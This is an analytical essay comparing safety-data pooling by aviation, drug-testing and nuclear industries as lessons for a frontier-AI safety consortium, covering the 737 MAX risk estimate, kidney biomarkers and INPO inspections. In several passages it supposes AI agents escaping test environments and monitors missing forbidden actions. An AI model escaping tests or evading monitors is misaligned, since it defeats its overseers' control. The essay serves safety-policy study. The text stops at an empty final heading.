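Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told senators that the company had relied on long-standing industry standards for pilots' response times, and that these had fallen short. In the same exchange, published as Senator Maria Cantwell's *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (2019), his chief engineer conceded that, in hindsight, Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS had been wrong. Boeing had trusted an industry-wide standard to predict how airline pilots would respond to a function they had never encountered.

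### The FAA's estimate

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. Just over a week later, Boeing sent a bulletin and the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle a runaway stabilizer. Neither document mentioned MCAS. Boeing told airlines about it on 10 November.

The FAA then estimated how many more of the aircraft would crash. It used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which helps the agency decide whether an aircraft is unsafe and what to do about it, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). The analysis, dated 3 December 2018, covered a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. The analysts assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly to a false MCAS activation.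 They also assumed that a crash would kill everyone aboard, plus five people on the ground for every 100 on the aircraft. They expected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if Boeing never fixed MCAS, even with the emergency directive in force.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee describes this as one fatal crash every two years. That is the average over the fleet's life, but in late 2018 only a few hundred of the 4,800 aircraft existed. A rough calculation better estimates the risk the FAA thought it was taking in the meantime.

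A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years. Fifteen crashes in that time, at one per 100 false activations, would imply 1,500 false activations, or about one per 96 aircraft-years. Between the two accidents, the fleet grew from roughly 240 aircraft to 387 and flew for about 110 aircraft-years. The FAA's figures therefore imply about one false activation in that period, with only about a 1% chance that it would end in a crash. The agency expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, so waiting a few months may have looked tolerable.

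The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. If half of all crews had failed, the same arithmetic would give a more than 40% chance of another crash in those months, and about 750 crashes over the life of the fleet. The second crash is much less surprising on that assumption than on the FAA's, though it doesn't prove that the true figure was anywhere near half.

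The FAA had little data to support its choice. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes a later National Academies review that criticised TARAM for producing very precise numbers from subjective judgments. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reported that the inspector general also found a lack of quantifiable data on human factors. The analysts also did not fully understand the system whose risk they were calculating. The FAA began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS in early January 2019, a month after the estimate, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

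### The second crash and the grounding

The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, and his colleagues described the Lion Air accident to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Bahrami later told committee staff that pilots were part of the system and that the FAA relied on them to intervene. He said he had not known the details of the estimate, and the committee could not find out which senior officials had.

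On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. By 12 March regulators in China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA's acting head said the agency's review of aggregate safety performance from operators and pilots showed "no systemic performance issues".

He may well have been right about the data. Only 74 of the 387 aircraft flew for US airlines, the main contributors to ASIAS. The FAA's estimate implies that those 74 together would have had less than one false MCAS activation a year, too few for anyone to see a trend in their records.

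Boeing persuaded the FAA the next morning with much more specific evidence. It showed officials an overlay of the two crashed planes' flight paths, which looked alike. It also told them that a part from the Ethiopian wreckage showed the wing flaps had been retracted, a condition for MCAS to operate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon. AVweb reported that the inspector general found the agency had waited to obtain and interpret more detailed data, and had not overridden its own staff's recommendations. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

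### What happens to a pool when the design changes

In 2019, ASIAS studied the risk of runaway stabilizer events on the 737 MAX. The programme's published history gives neither the month nor the findings, so the study can't count as an ignored warning, and it may well have come after the second crash. Because a stabilizer can run away for reasons unrelated to MCAS, analysts could at least compare the MAX with older aircraft. But they first had to know to look at the stabilizer, and they learned this from an accident investigation and from Boeing.

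Most of the pooled records remained useful when the MAX arrived. The new aircraft used the same airports and flew over the same hills as the old ones, so a study of false terrain warnings still applied to it. However, knowledge of what happens when one sensor fails went out of date. The claim that pooling needs stable technology is therefore too broad, although past records are nearly useless for a function that has just entered service.

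The same distinction should hold for frontier AI. If an AI agent escapes from a test because somebody left a network connection open, other companies can learn from the mistake whichever model they run. But a report on how a particular model behaves under pressure may be of little use once its successor is released. An AI pool would probably lose more of its value with each new product than ASIAS did with the MAX, but not all of it.

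### Certification and the secrets of a manufacturer

Aviation relies on certification, rather than pooling, to catch the dangers of a new design. Before an aircraft enters service, its manufacturer must show the regulator, through tests and safety assessments, that the design meets the rules. The regulator sees confidential engineering work that a rival never would. DOT Office of Inspector General investigators found that Boeing applied in January 2012 for an amended type certificate, which covers changes to an existing aircraft. The review then depended heavily on what Boeing and the FAA treated as new.

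Boeing had commercial reasons to play down how new MCAS was. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost its customers money. In 2013 a group of employees worried that if they stressed that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They agreed to call it MCAS inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf accepted the plan.

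Boeing denies hiding anything and says it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing supplied information. An international panel of regulators concluded that the information reached disconnected groups in fragments, which made the system's implications hard to recognise.

Boeing then changed MCAS during flight testing and did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Within hours of approving the redesign in March 2016, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing engineers had already questioned the system's reliance on a single sensor. The company did not pass these concerns to the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to.

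The inspector general nevertheless found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The process itself was partly at fault, because the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models, HSToday reported. A safety consortium could not easily have made up for this, because Boeing held the decisive facts and had not given all of them even to the FAA.

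### Are AI developers more like Boeing or like an airline?

AI developers resemble Boeing and Airbus in several ways more than they resemble airlines, the comparison most proposals for an AI consortium use. They are few, they compete on design, and they keep the details secret. A developer that explains why its model misbehaved may reveal how it trained the model.

Boeing and Airbus both sit on CAST, which makes this comparison less discouraging. There they can help to analyse accidents, interpret airlines' records and agree on remedies without showing each other their unfinished designs or internal hazard ratings, which are examined during certification. Rivals can evidently cooperate on safety when a separate body is responsible for inspecting what they keep confidential.

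They also include airlines. Fifty-nine carriers flew the MAX at the time of the second crash, with fewer than seven aircraft each on average. A consortium of only the two manufacturers would have had far less to pool. In AI, the nearest equivalent to the airlines is the many businesses that run agents on the same few models, and a consortium of developers alone would leave them out.

Boeing sells its aircraft to customers who operate them, while the leading AI developers mostly run their models on their own computers. The developers therefore hold operating records that Boeing would have to get from its customers. They can also withdraw or alter a model much faster than Boeing could repair the MAX.

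AI developers may also be more like airlines than aircraft manufacturers in how far they share the same dangers. MCAS was a Boeing design, and Airbus had no copy of it to fix. AI developers use similar training methods, so a failure in one company's model is a reason for the others to check theirs.

AI developers therefore compete as aircraft manufacturers do, even though they have hazards in common, as airlines do. This makes pooling safety information more valuable to them than it is to Boeing and Airbus, and also harder to arrange.

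A consortium would probably hear about operating mistakes first and new design features last. Boeing's conduct also suggests that if a new capability required extra tests, a developer would have a reason to present it as a small extension of an old one. AI companies like to advertise what is new, which gives them a reason not to downplay it, though perhaps a weaker one when the capability is dangerous.

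Even a regulator with legal powers has trouble getting independent evidence from a manufacturer. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found those processes ineffective more than five years after the second crash. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that while the FAA was recertifying the MAX, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The FAA had assumed a failure rate of one in 100 for that same pilot response.

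## Drug toxicity consortia: how rivals agreed on what to measure

When drug companies began to pool their safety tests, they had no agreed way to tell early that a drug was damaging a patient's kidneys. Their experience helps test the claim that rivals can't pool safety information until they agree on how to measure the danger. The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium compared companies' tests for organ damage, and a European project called eTOX pooled their old animal studies.

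### A blood test that reacts too late

Before a company gives a new drug to people, it tests the drug on animals, and a pathologist examines their organs under a microscope. Doctors can't routinely examine trial volunteers' organs this way, so to detect kidney damage they rely on blood levels of creatinine and urea nitrogen, two waste products that healthy kidneys remove. Because kidneys have spare capacity, both levels can look normal even when kidney tissue is injured. The Institute of Medicine's *Accelerating the Development of Biomarkers for Drug Safety* (2009) calls this pair of tests a "flawed gold standard".

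If a drug harmed rats' kidneys, its maker might abandon it because there was no way to detect kidney damage early enough to protect people in a trial. Yet only 40% to 60% of harmful effects seen in animals predict harm in humans, so some of the abandoned drugs may have been safe. Merck reported that kidney injury was the second most common reason for dropping a drug, after liver damage.

Several companies had developed better toxicity tests of their own. The US drug regulator, the FDA, could make little use of them because no independent party had validated them, according to Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006). In March 2006, the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a non-profit in Arizona, set up the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium. Merck, Novartis, Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and other members agreed to disclose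 their methods and try out one another's. C-Path would summarise the results for the FDA, which advised the consortium without joining it.

The consortium later grew to 17 drug companies. Even then, there was little consensus on how to use such tests when deciding which drugs to develop, according to a Nature Biotechnology press release.

### Checking urine against tissue

A biomarker is a measurable sign of what is happening in the body. Healthy rat kidneys make very little of a protein called kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1). Injured kidney cells make much more, and part of the protein breaks off into the urine. Albumin, a common blood protein, turns up in urine when the kidney's filters leak or its tubules fail to reabsorb the albumin that has passed through.

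The consortium considered 22 markers and put forward seven, since many of the others had too little data. Blank, De Felice and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the FDA in *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (2009). Researchers had given rats various doses of substances known to harm the kidney, such as the cancer drug cisplatin and the antibiotic gentamicin. They collected the rats' urine, killed them and graded the damage in a slice of kidney on a scale from 0 to 5.

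To use a marker, a company has to choose a level that counts as an alarm. Two fractions describe how well that level works:

sensitivity = damaged rats above the level ÷ all damaged rats

specificity = undamaged rats below the level ÷ all undamaged rats

A lower alarm level catches more damage but also causes more false alarms. To compare markers without picking a level, the analysts plotted sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible level and measured the area under the curve. That area equals the chance that a randomly chosen damaged rat has a higher reading than a randomly chosen undamaged one. A perfect marker scores 1, and a useless one scores 0.5. The European Medicines Agency's *Final conclusions on the pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009) gives these scores from the Novartis studies:

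| Test | Damage to the tubules | Damage to the filters |
|---|---|---|
| KIM-1 (urine) | 0.89 | not listed |
| Clusterin (urine) | 0.85 | not listed |
| Cystatin C (urine) | not listed | 0.90 |
| β2-microglobulin (urine) | not listed | 0.89 |
| Total protein (urine) | not listed | 0.86 |
| Urea nitrogen (blood) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Creatinine (blood) | 0.72 | 0.55 |

Creatinine, which regulators had relied on for decades, was barely better than a coin toss at detecting damage to the filters.

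Most of the consortium's members contributed no rat studies to this submission. Novartis supplied 19, Merck 20 and the FDA four. KIM-1 was the only new marker all three measured, and cisplatin and gentamicin were the only kidney poisons all three tested.

Their results for KIM-1 were very close, even though Novartis used a different strain of rat. Limiting false alarms to 5% of undamaged rats would have required a threshold of 1.87 times the normal level at Novartis, 1.88 at Merck and 1.77 at the FDA. The laboratories never tested the same urine samples, so some of the agreement could be luck. Still, no company could have learned from its own studies alone that its threshold would work elsewhere.

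### Arguments about the standard

All these scores depended on the pathologists' judgment of the kidney slices. Merck and Novartis had to agree on a vocabulary for kidney damage and a scale for grading it, then defend their judgments to the regulators.

One argument was over rats that had been given a kidney poison and had high marker readings but healthy-looking kidneys. The companies wanted to leave these rats out, arguing that the marker might be detecting injury before a pathologist could see it, or that the damage might lie outside the single slice examined. The FDA's reviewers counted the rats as false alarms because nobody had shown that visible damage would follow. Any test more sensitive than the accepted standard faces this problem, since damage that only the new test detects will look like an error.

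The reviewers also worried that the pathologists had known which rats received poison and might have seen the damage they expected. They suggested that Merck and Novartis swap slides. The consortium instead sent 256 slides to a pathologist at SRI International, a research institute that took part in the consortium. He graded damage on a different scale and didn't use the agreed vocabulary. Novartis had not shuffled its slides, so he might have been able to guess which rats had received the higher doses.

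In 42% of cases, he and Novartis disagreed about whether a rat was injured at all. He found at least slight damage in 53 of 57 rats that Novartis had graded as undamaged. He also saw damage in 21 of 56 rats that Merck had passed as healthy, but most of it was mild inflammation that Merck considered normal in rats. Under Merck's definition, the count fell from 21 to eight, so much of his disagreement with Merck was about what to call damage.

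After the second reading of the Novartis slides, KIM-1 still scored higher than creatinine by the companies' preferred method of counting. KIM-1's score fell from 0.95 to 0.82, while creatinine's fell from 0.66 to 0.62. On Merck's slides, however, albumin no longer clearly beat the old blood tests.

An FDA experiment with mercury exposed another weakness of KIM-1. Rats given the highest dose had the worst grade of kidney damage, yet their KIM-1 rose less than their creatinine. Each group had only three rats, but the reviewers suggested that dying cells might have stopped making the protein. Like the collision alerts near Washington, KIM-1 could fail to give adequate warning when the danger was greatest. Companies therefore had good reason to keep using the old tests alongside the new ones.

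### What the regulators accepted

The consortium sent its first package in June 2007 and added eight supplements by November, many of them to answer reviewers' questions. The FDA accepted all seven markers in April 2008, about two years after the consortium's launch (*Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity*, 2008). European regulators reached the same conclusion. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA, EMA to Consider Additional Drug Safety Test Results* (2008), this was the first use of a framework that let companies send one application to both agencies.

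The agencies accepted the markers only for voluntary use in detecting sudden kidney damage in rats, and companies still had to run the old blood tests and examine the tissue. Neither agency approved the markers for routine monitoring of people, because the studies had not shown clearly enough how marker levels rise and fall as a kidney is injured and heals. Doctors need to know this when they decide whether stopping a drug will be enough.

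Getting a kidney panel accepted for human trials took another ten years. In 2018 the FDA qualified a combined measure of six urine markers for early trials in healthy volunteers when researchers already suspect that a drug may harm the kidneys. The measure applies to groups of volunteers on the same dose and can't be used to monitor one person. According to C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, the organisation and a partner submitted a plan for another kidney panel in September 2022. The FDA accepted the plan in December 2024, which only allowed them to submit the full evidence.

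At that speed, a frontier AI developer would replace its best model several times before a regulator approved the plan for a test. Drug companies can tolerate the delay because kidneys don't change, and a marker that worked in rats in 2008 still works in them today.

C-Path says that members have shared more than 90 laboratory and animal studies and more than ten clinical ones, and that the FDA has also qualified a marker for liver damage. C-Path's figures are self-reported and measure activity rather than injuries prevented. *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury*, a 2020 review by kidney specialists, recommends using injury markers early in drug development. It expresses only a hope that the 2018 panel can be extended to later trials, which test whether a treatment works.

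### Thirteen companies open their archives

In 2008 a group of industry toxicologists realised that their companies together held the largest collection of unpublished, high-quality animal toxicity studies, but the companies could hardly use it. *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* (Briggs, Cases et al., 2012) reports that none of the 13 companies that later joined eTOX could tell from its own records which kind of liver damage its compounds most often caused in rats.

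The companies had the information because official laboratory practice rules had required them to run and archive these studies to a high standard since 1981. But the results were in paper files and PDFs. AI developers' logs may be in a similar state.

The eTOX project began in January 2010 under the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry. Seven academic institutes and five smaller firms joined the 13 companies. They agreed on a database layout and common terms, and contractors helped extract the results from the old reports. By 2014 the companies had contributed more than 4,000 studies, according to *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*. They had been running about 925 new repeated-dose studies a year, so the pool was equivalent to roughly four years' work.

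Lhasa Limited, a British charity, hosted the database as the trusted third party, or "honest broker". Lhasa had already handled confidential data on impurities in drugs. A company could open a study to everyone in the project or mark it confidential, in which case only the company and Lhasa could see it. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* adds that anyone in the project who wanted to build a model with confidential data had to sign a secrecy agreement with the data's owner.

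The project also considered ways to use a molecule without revealing it. A computer can turn a chemical structure into a list of numerical properties, and if the right properties are chosen, nobody can work out the structure from them. A model could then learn from a compound's toxicity while its structure stayed secret. The finished software was to run behind each company's firewall, so its chemists could check a new compound without telling anyone about it.

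The simplest way to use the pool was to look up what similar compounds had done to animals. If five compounds with the same chemical feature had damaged rats' livers, a chemist might change that feature in a new drug before testing it.

Computer models that predict toxicity were harder to build. Existing models worked reasonably well for some simple effects, such as whether a compound blocks hERG, a channel in heart cells that helps keep the heartbeat regular. Damage to a whole organ also depends on the dose, how the body breaks the drug down, and many biological processes at once. Earlier models of organ damage had predicted poorly, partly because they were trained on small, narrow sets of compounds. A bigger pool of compounds could help, but Briggs and colleagues still described the project's modelling results as limited in 2012.

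A 2019 symposium report, *Unlocking the potential of in silico chemical safety assessment*, was more enthusiastic. It credited eTOX with demonstrable success and said that eTOX and its successor, eTRANSAFE, had shown how companies could share data they once considered too sensitive, though at a cost. This is good evidence that the sharing worked, but weaker evidence that the models can predict how an unfamiliar drug will affect an organ.

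### Why companies share failed drugs

A drug still in development is the hardest to share because rivals can learn from its structure which chemistry looks promising and possibly which disease process the company is trying to change. A leak before the company files for a patent could also prevent it from getting one, because an invention generally has to be new to qualify.

A company has less to hide once the patent office publishes a molecule's structure. Rivals can read about the molecule, but they can't legally sell it until the patent expires. An old drug's toxicity record then reveals little that rivals could use to compete, and an abandoned compound has no sales to protect. Records of abandoned compounds are especially useful to other companies because the few toxicity studies that companies publish mostly concern drugs that reached the market.

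Companies disagreed about what was safe to share. Briggs and colleagues report that some regarded data on drugs already on sale as the most sensitive, while others worried most about drugs in development. Even an abandoned compound could become valuable again, as sildenafil did when Pfizer sold it as Viagra after it had disappointed as a heart drug. Most of the companies therefore needed permission from research chiefs and patent staff for each compound or report, but Bayer worked out a general procedure.

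The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium largely avoided this problem in its kidney work by using well-known poisons. Its later studies of pancreatic injury included members' own experimental drugs, which C-Path lists only as "proprietary drug candidates". Members could patent the testing methods they developed together but had to let other members use them, according to Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners*. This allowed a company to reveal how a test worked without giving up ownership of it.

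An AI developer's closest equivalent to a failed compound is a retired or cancelled model. Sharing that model's safety record would probably harm the developer less than sharing the record of a model on sale, but it could still reveal secrets, because developers reuse training methods from one model to the next. Patents would offer less protection than they do in medicine, because a developer can't easily tell whether a rival has copied its training method.

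### Whether agreement came first

The drug companies joined the consortium because they lacked agreed markers. Together they developed the seven markers, the shared vocabulary and the matching alarm levels. In this case, cooperation came before settled safety measures, contrary to sceptics who say that pooling must wait for them.

The companies had arguably agreed on something more basic, since everyone accepted that a good test should match the damage visible in a kidney. Pathologists disagreed about where damage began, but they could look at the same slide and trace many of their disagreements to a definition. Researchers could also poison some rats and not others, and see which markers responded. Disputes over how to measure AI risk are a more serious obstacle where developers have no comparable evidence to check their measures against, though they do have it for some dangers.

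The companies also had a regulator whose approval of a marker was worth money. The Institute of Medicine pointed out that companies had few reasons to add an unapproved marker to an official study and many reasons not to. An alarming result that nobody knew how to interpret could presumably delay a promising drug. Once the FDA had accepted a marker for a particular use, a company no longer had to defend it from scratch in every application. Companies outside the consortium could use the accepted markers too, but members still had a reason to do the work, because a test that only one company trusted was of little use in getting a drug approved.

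The regulators also ended arguments that the companies could otherwise have continued for years. They decided how to count the poisoned rats whose kidneys looked healthy, asked for the second reading of the slides, and then accepted the markers for a limited purpose despite the disagreements.

AI developers could appoint an outside body to referee such disputes, but the reward for taking part would be harder to reproduce. A drug company that helps develop a better kidney test may be able to save a drug it would otherwise have abandoned, whereas an AI developer that helps develop a better test for dangerous abilities may only find a reason to delay its own model, unless a government, an insurer or a large customer rewards it for passing.

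## Nuclear operators: sharing after rare disasters and across the Cold War

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. The public reaction kept American nuclear power from expanding for more than three decades, which also hurt utilities that had made no mistake. That December the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects its members' plants and shares what it learns.

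Meltdowns are so rare that hardly any utility has had one to learn from. INPO is therefore a good test of whether firms have anything useful to share when they don't know how often the disaster they fear will happen. Soviet and Western operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) together in Moscow, so it is a test of whether geopolitical rivalry prevents sharing.

American utilities were not close before the Three Mile Island accident. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter from the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, considers whether oil companies could copy INPO. It cites Joseph Rees's history of the institute, in which officials remembered each utility as an "island unto itself". The utilities' later cohesion, which AI developers seem to lack, was largely a result of the accident. This is only mildly encouraging, since AI developers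 would have to organise without such an accident or wait for one.

### Inspectors from other plants

In 2011 INPO had 26 member utilities, which ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. It inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit.

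The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site. It watched crews handle simulated emergencies and looked at how maintenance, engineering and training worked together. It then took a week or two to write its report and review it with INPO's president. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to settle for ticking boxes. On a private website, it posted lessons that other plants could use, without naming the plant they came from. It later checked whether the plant had fixed its problems.

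The visiting engineers also take ideas home. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. It had a budget of about $110 million and roughly 375 permanent and loaned staff.

An AI developer that copied this practice would have to let a competitor's engineers watch its staff for two weeks. A utility reveals much less, since its visitors mainly see how well it runs a familiar kind of machine. Many American utilities also had no competitors for their customers when they founded INPO. Some now compete and still share, but they withhold power-market data and are not allowed to use INPO's information to gain a commercial advantage.

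The oil commission found offshore drilling less suited to such inspections. Oil companies kept moving to new places with new equipment, and the head of the federal drilling regulator warned that inspectors might see proprietary technology. The commission still recommended an industry safety institute, with inspections that protected trade secrets. It also wanted the institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, because the public would not trust an inspector that also campaigned against regulation.

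### Grades, insurance and the regulator

INPO grades each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a much reduced margin of safety). The grades grew out of a 1983 workshop for chief executives, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

At a private meeting each year, INPO's president tells the utilities' chief executives every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. In 2011 about 40% of sites had a 1, another 40% to 50% had a 2, and most of the others had a 3 or a 4. A chief executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting, and a plant with a 5 had to shut down. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

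Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear units but knew less about two of its coal-fired ones. He said executives paid attention because "we sink or swim together".

Everyone in the room knows whose plant got the 4, but INPO keeps the grades from the public. Because this arrangement does not rely on anonymity among members, the small number of frontier AI developers would not rule out a similar one, provided that they could tolerate their rivals knowing about their failures.

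Owners also face financial pressure. They insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which has access to INPO's assessments and charges lower premiums for sites with top grades. The grades are especially useful to the insurer because meltdowns are too rare for it to set premiums from past claims alone. An owner that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and no owner had tried this by 2011.

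INPO can also suspend a member, although it had never done so by 2007. It cannot close a plant, whereas the NRC can suspend or revoke a licence. INPO keeps most of its findings from the NRC, but tells it about serious problems at particular plants.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much INPO and the NRC needed each other. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting widespread safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. Only then did a panel of industry experts, convened by INPO, condemn the owner's plan for restarting it. This peer pressure helped to remove several top executives in 1988, more than three years after INPO's inspectors first reported the problems.

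### INPO's record and its newest critics

According to INPO's figures, a typical American reactor in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91% and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. But the NRC also tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island, and these figures can't be used to separate the effect of that from INPO's.

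Utilities had a commercial reason to cooperate, because a plant that breaks down less often sells more electricity. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an INPO executive who put the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. AI developers may gain in the same way from fixing faults that annoy customers.

INPO also missed a problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO blamed the plant's weak safety culture and had managers at every American nuclear station study the case. Greenpeace cites the near miss as evidence that INPO doesn't work, and complains that the public can't see INPO's findings. The Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

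The newest reactor companies are less convinced that they need INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to another thought it was too early to commit to rules designed for large conventional plants. Several others said they might join later, and many won't run a reactor for years. These start-ups resemble AI developers more closely than the old utilities do, since they have novel designs, investors to satisfy and no past accidents.

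The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less, under a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens. Its chairman justifies the plan partly by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture, and says INPO's inspections are far more intrusive than the NRC's. A government could likewise cite a successful AI consortium as a reason to weaken the regulator that made companies take the consortium seriously.

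### Estimating a meltdown without waiting for one

INPO's members pool records of pump, valve and generator failures, which happen often enough to count. Analysts use these records in probabilistic risk assessment.

Take an invented reactor that needs electricity to pump cooling water through its core. If the grid fails, either of two diesel generators can run the pumps. If neither starts, the crew has a few hours to restore power before the core melts. Suppose that

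- the grid fails once in 20 years, a rate of 0.05 a year
- each generator fails to start one time in 50, a probability of 0.02
- the crew fails to restore power in time one time in five, a probability of 0.2

If the generators fail independently, the rate of meltdowns by this path is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.000004 a year

or one in 250,000 years.

But the same mechanic may have serviced both generators, or both may have bad fuel. Suppose that one generator failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other generator. When the first fails, the chance that the second fails too is then 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.02) = 0.118, instead of 0.02. The rate becomes

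0.05 × 0.02 × 0.118 × 0.2 = 0.0000236 a year

or about one in 42,000 years. One shared weakness has made a meltdown six times as likely.

Now suppose the plant stands on a coast where, once in 1,000 years, a wave knocks out the grid connection and both generators, causing so much damage that the crew fails to restore power half the time. This path adds 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 meltdowns a year, about 21 times as much as the other path, bringing the total to about one meltdown in 1,900 years. An analyst who left out the wave would greatly underestimate the risk, even with perfect data on every generator.

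Pooling data helps with the first of these steps. If the plant tests each generator once a month, it makes 24 test starts a year and has about one failure every two years, so it would need decades to estimate the failure rate precisely. A hundred such plants would have about 48 failures in one year, enough to make a reasonable estimate and identify some of the shared causes. INPO ran a database of equipment failures for this sort of purpose and gave the NRC access to it.

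Firms can therefore pool data even without a base rate for the catastrophe itself. AI developers could, for instance, pool the rate at which a monitoring system misses a forbidden action, and check whether several monitors miss the same ones. The hard part is still the later steps of an AI catastrophe, which nobody can calculate the way engineers calculate how quickly a reactor core overheats once the pumps stop.

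### Scoring a near miss

The NRC's precursor programme, whose early results Sattison reported, applies event trees to incidents that have already happened at plants. Analysts enter what happened into a model of the plant and calculate how likely the event was to end in core damage. They assign a failure probability of 1 to equipment that failed, but keep the usual probability for equipment that worked, because it might have failed on another day.

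Suppose that the grid fails at the invented plant and both generators start normally. Leaving out the wave, the score is

1 × 0.02 × 0.118 × 0.2 = 0.00047

or about one chance in 2,100 of a meltdown. If one generator had failed to start, the score would be

1 × 1 × 0.118 × 0.2 = 0.0236

or about one in 42. Both events ended safely, but the second was 50 times as dangerous.

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if the score is at least one in 1,000. It scored Davis-Besse at about six in 1,000. The FAA's reviewers had no comparable score for the close encounters around Washington's airport.

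A score depends on the assumptions in the analysts' model. If they had assumed that the two generators always failed independently, they would have scored the second event at 0.004, about a sixth of the score they gave it. A frontier AI developer that scored every escape from a test environment would have to guess at the later steps, but the scores could still rank incidents that differ only in their early steps, such as whether a monitor noticed the escape.

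### Predicted and observed meltdowns

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark for an acceptable plant, and the models for many plants give lower rates. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Accidents melted or destroyed five of their cores, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one core per 2,900 reactor-years, more than three times the benchmark rate.

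How bad this record looks depends on whether one counts reactors or accidents. At the benchmark rate, the expected number of cases in 14,500 reactor-years is 1.45. If every reactor fails independently, the chance of five or more is only 1.6%. But one wave caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so it may be fairer to count three accidents. The chance of three or more is 18%, which is not surprisingly low. A rate of one in 100,000 looks too low to be the world average even if one counts accidents, because the chance of three or more would then have been about one in 2,200.

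The physicist Suvrat Raju argued in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) that the accident record rules out the industry's predictions with very high confidence, even allowing for reasonable differences in safety between countries and periods. In 2014, the economists Rangel and Lévêque objected to simpler statistical methods because these treat accidents as independent. Using a method that gives recent accidents more weight, they found that Fukushima caused a tenfold increase in the estimated risk of a meltdown somewhere in the world in the following year. One accident could change the estimate that much because so few are on record.

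A defender of the models can fairly reply that a world average does not describe any particular plant. Western countries did not use Chernobyl's reactor design for their power stations, and a tsunami cannot reach an inland plant. This defence works for an individual plant if its analysts have thought of everything that could destroy it. It is less convincing for the industry as a whole, because Fukushima's owner would have said the same about its own plant in 2010.

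American reactors have had no meltdown since Three Mile Island. Roughly 100 reactors over 46 years make about 4,600 reactor-years, which by the 3/n rule excludes only meltdown rates above about one in 1,500 reactor-years. This excellent record therefore cannot confirm that American plants meet the benchmark of one in 10,000. The industry has pooled its experience for nearly half a century without establishing how likely a meltdown is. The pooling has still been useful, because a plant can repair a generator without knowing that probability.

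### Moscow, May 1989

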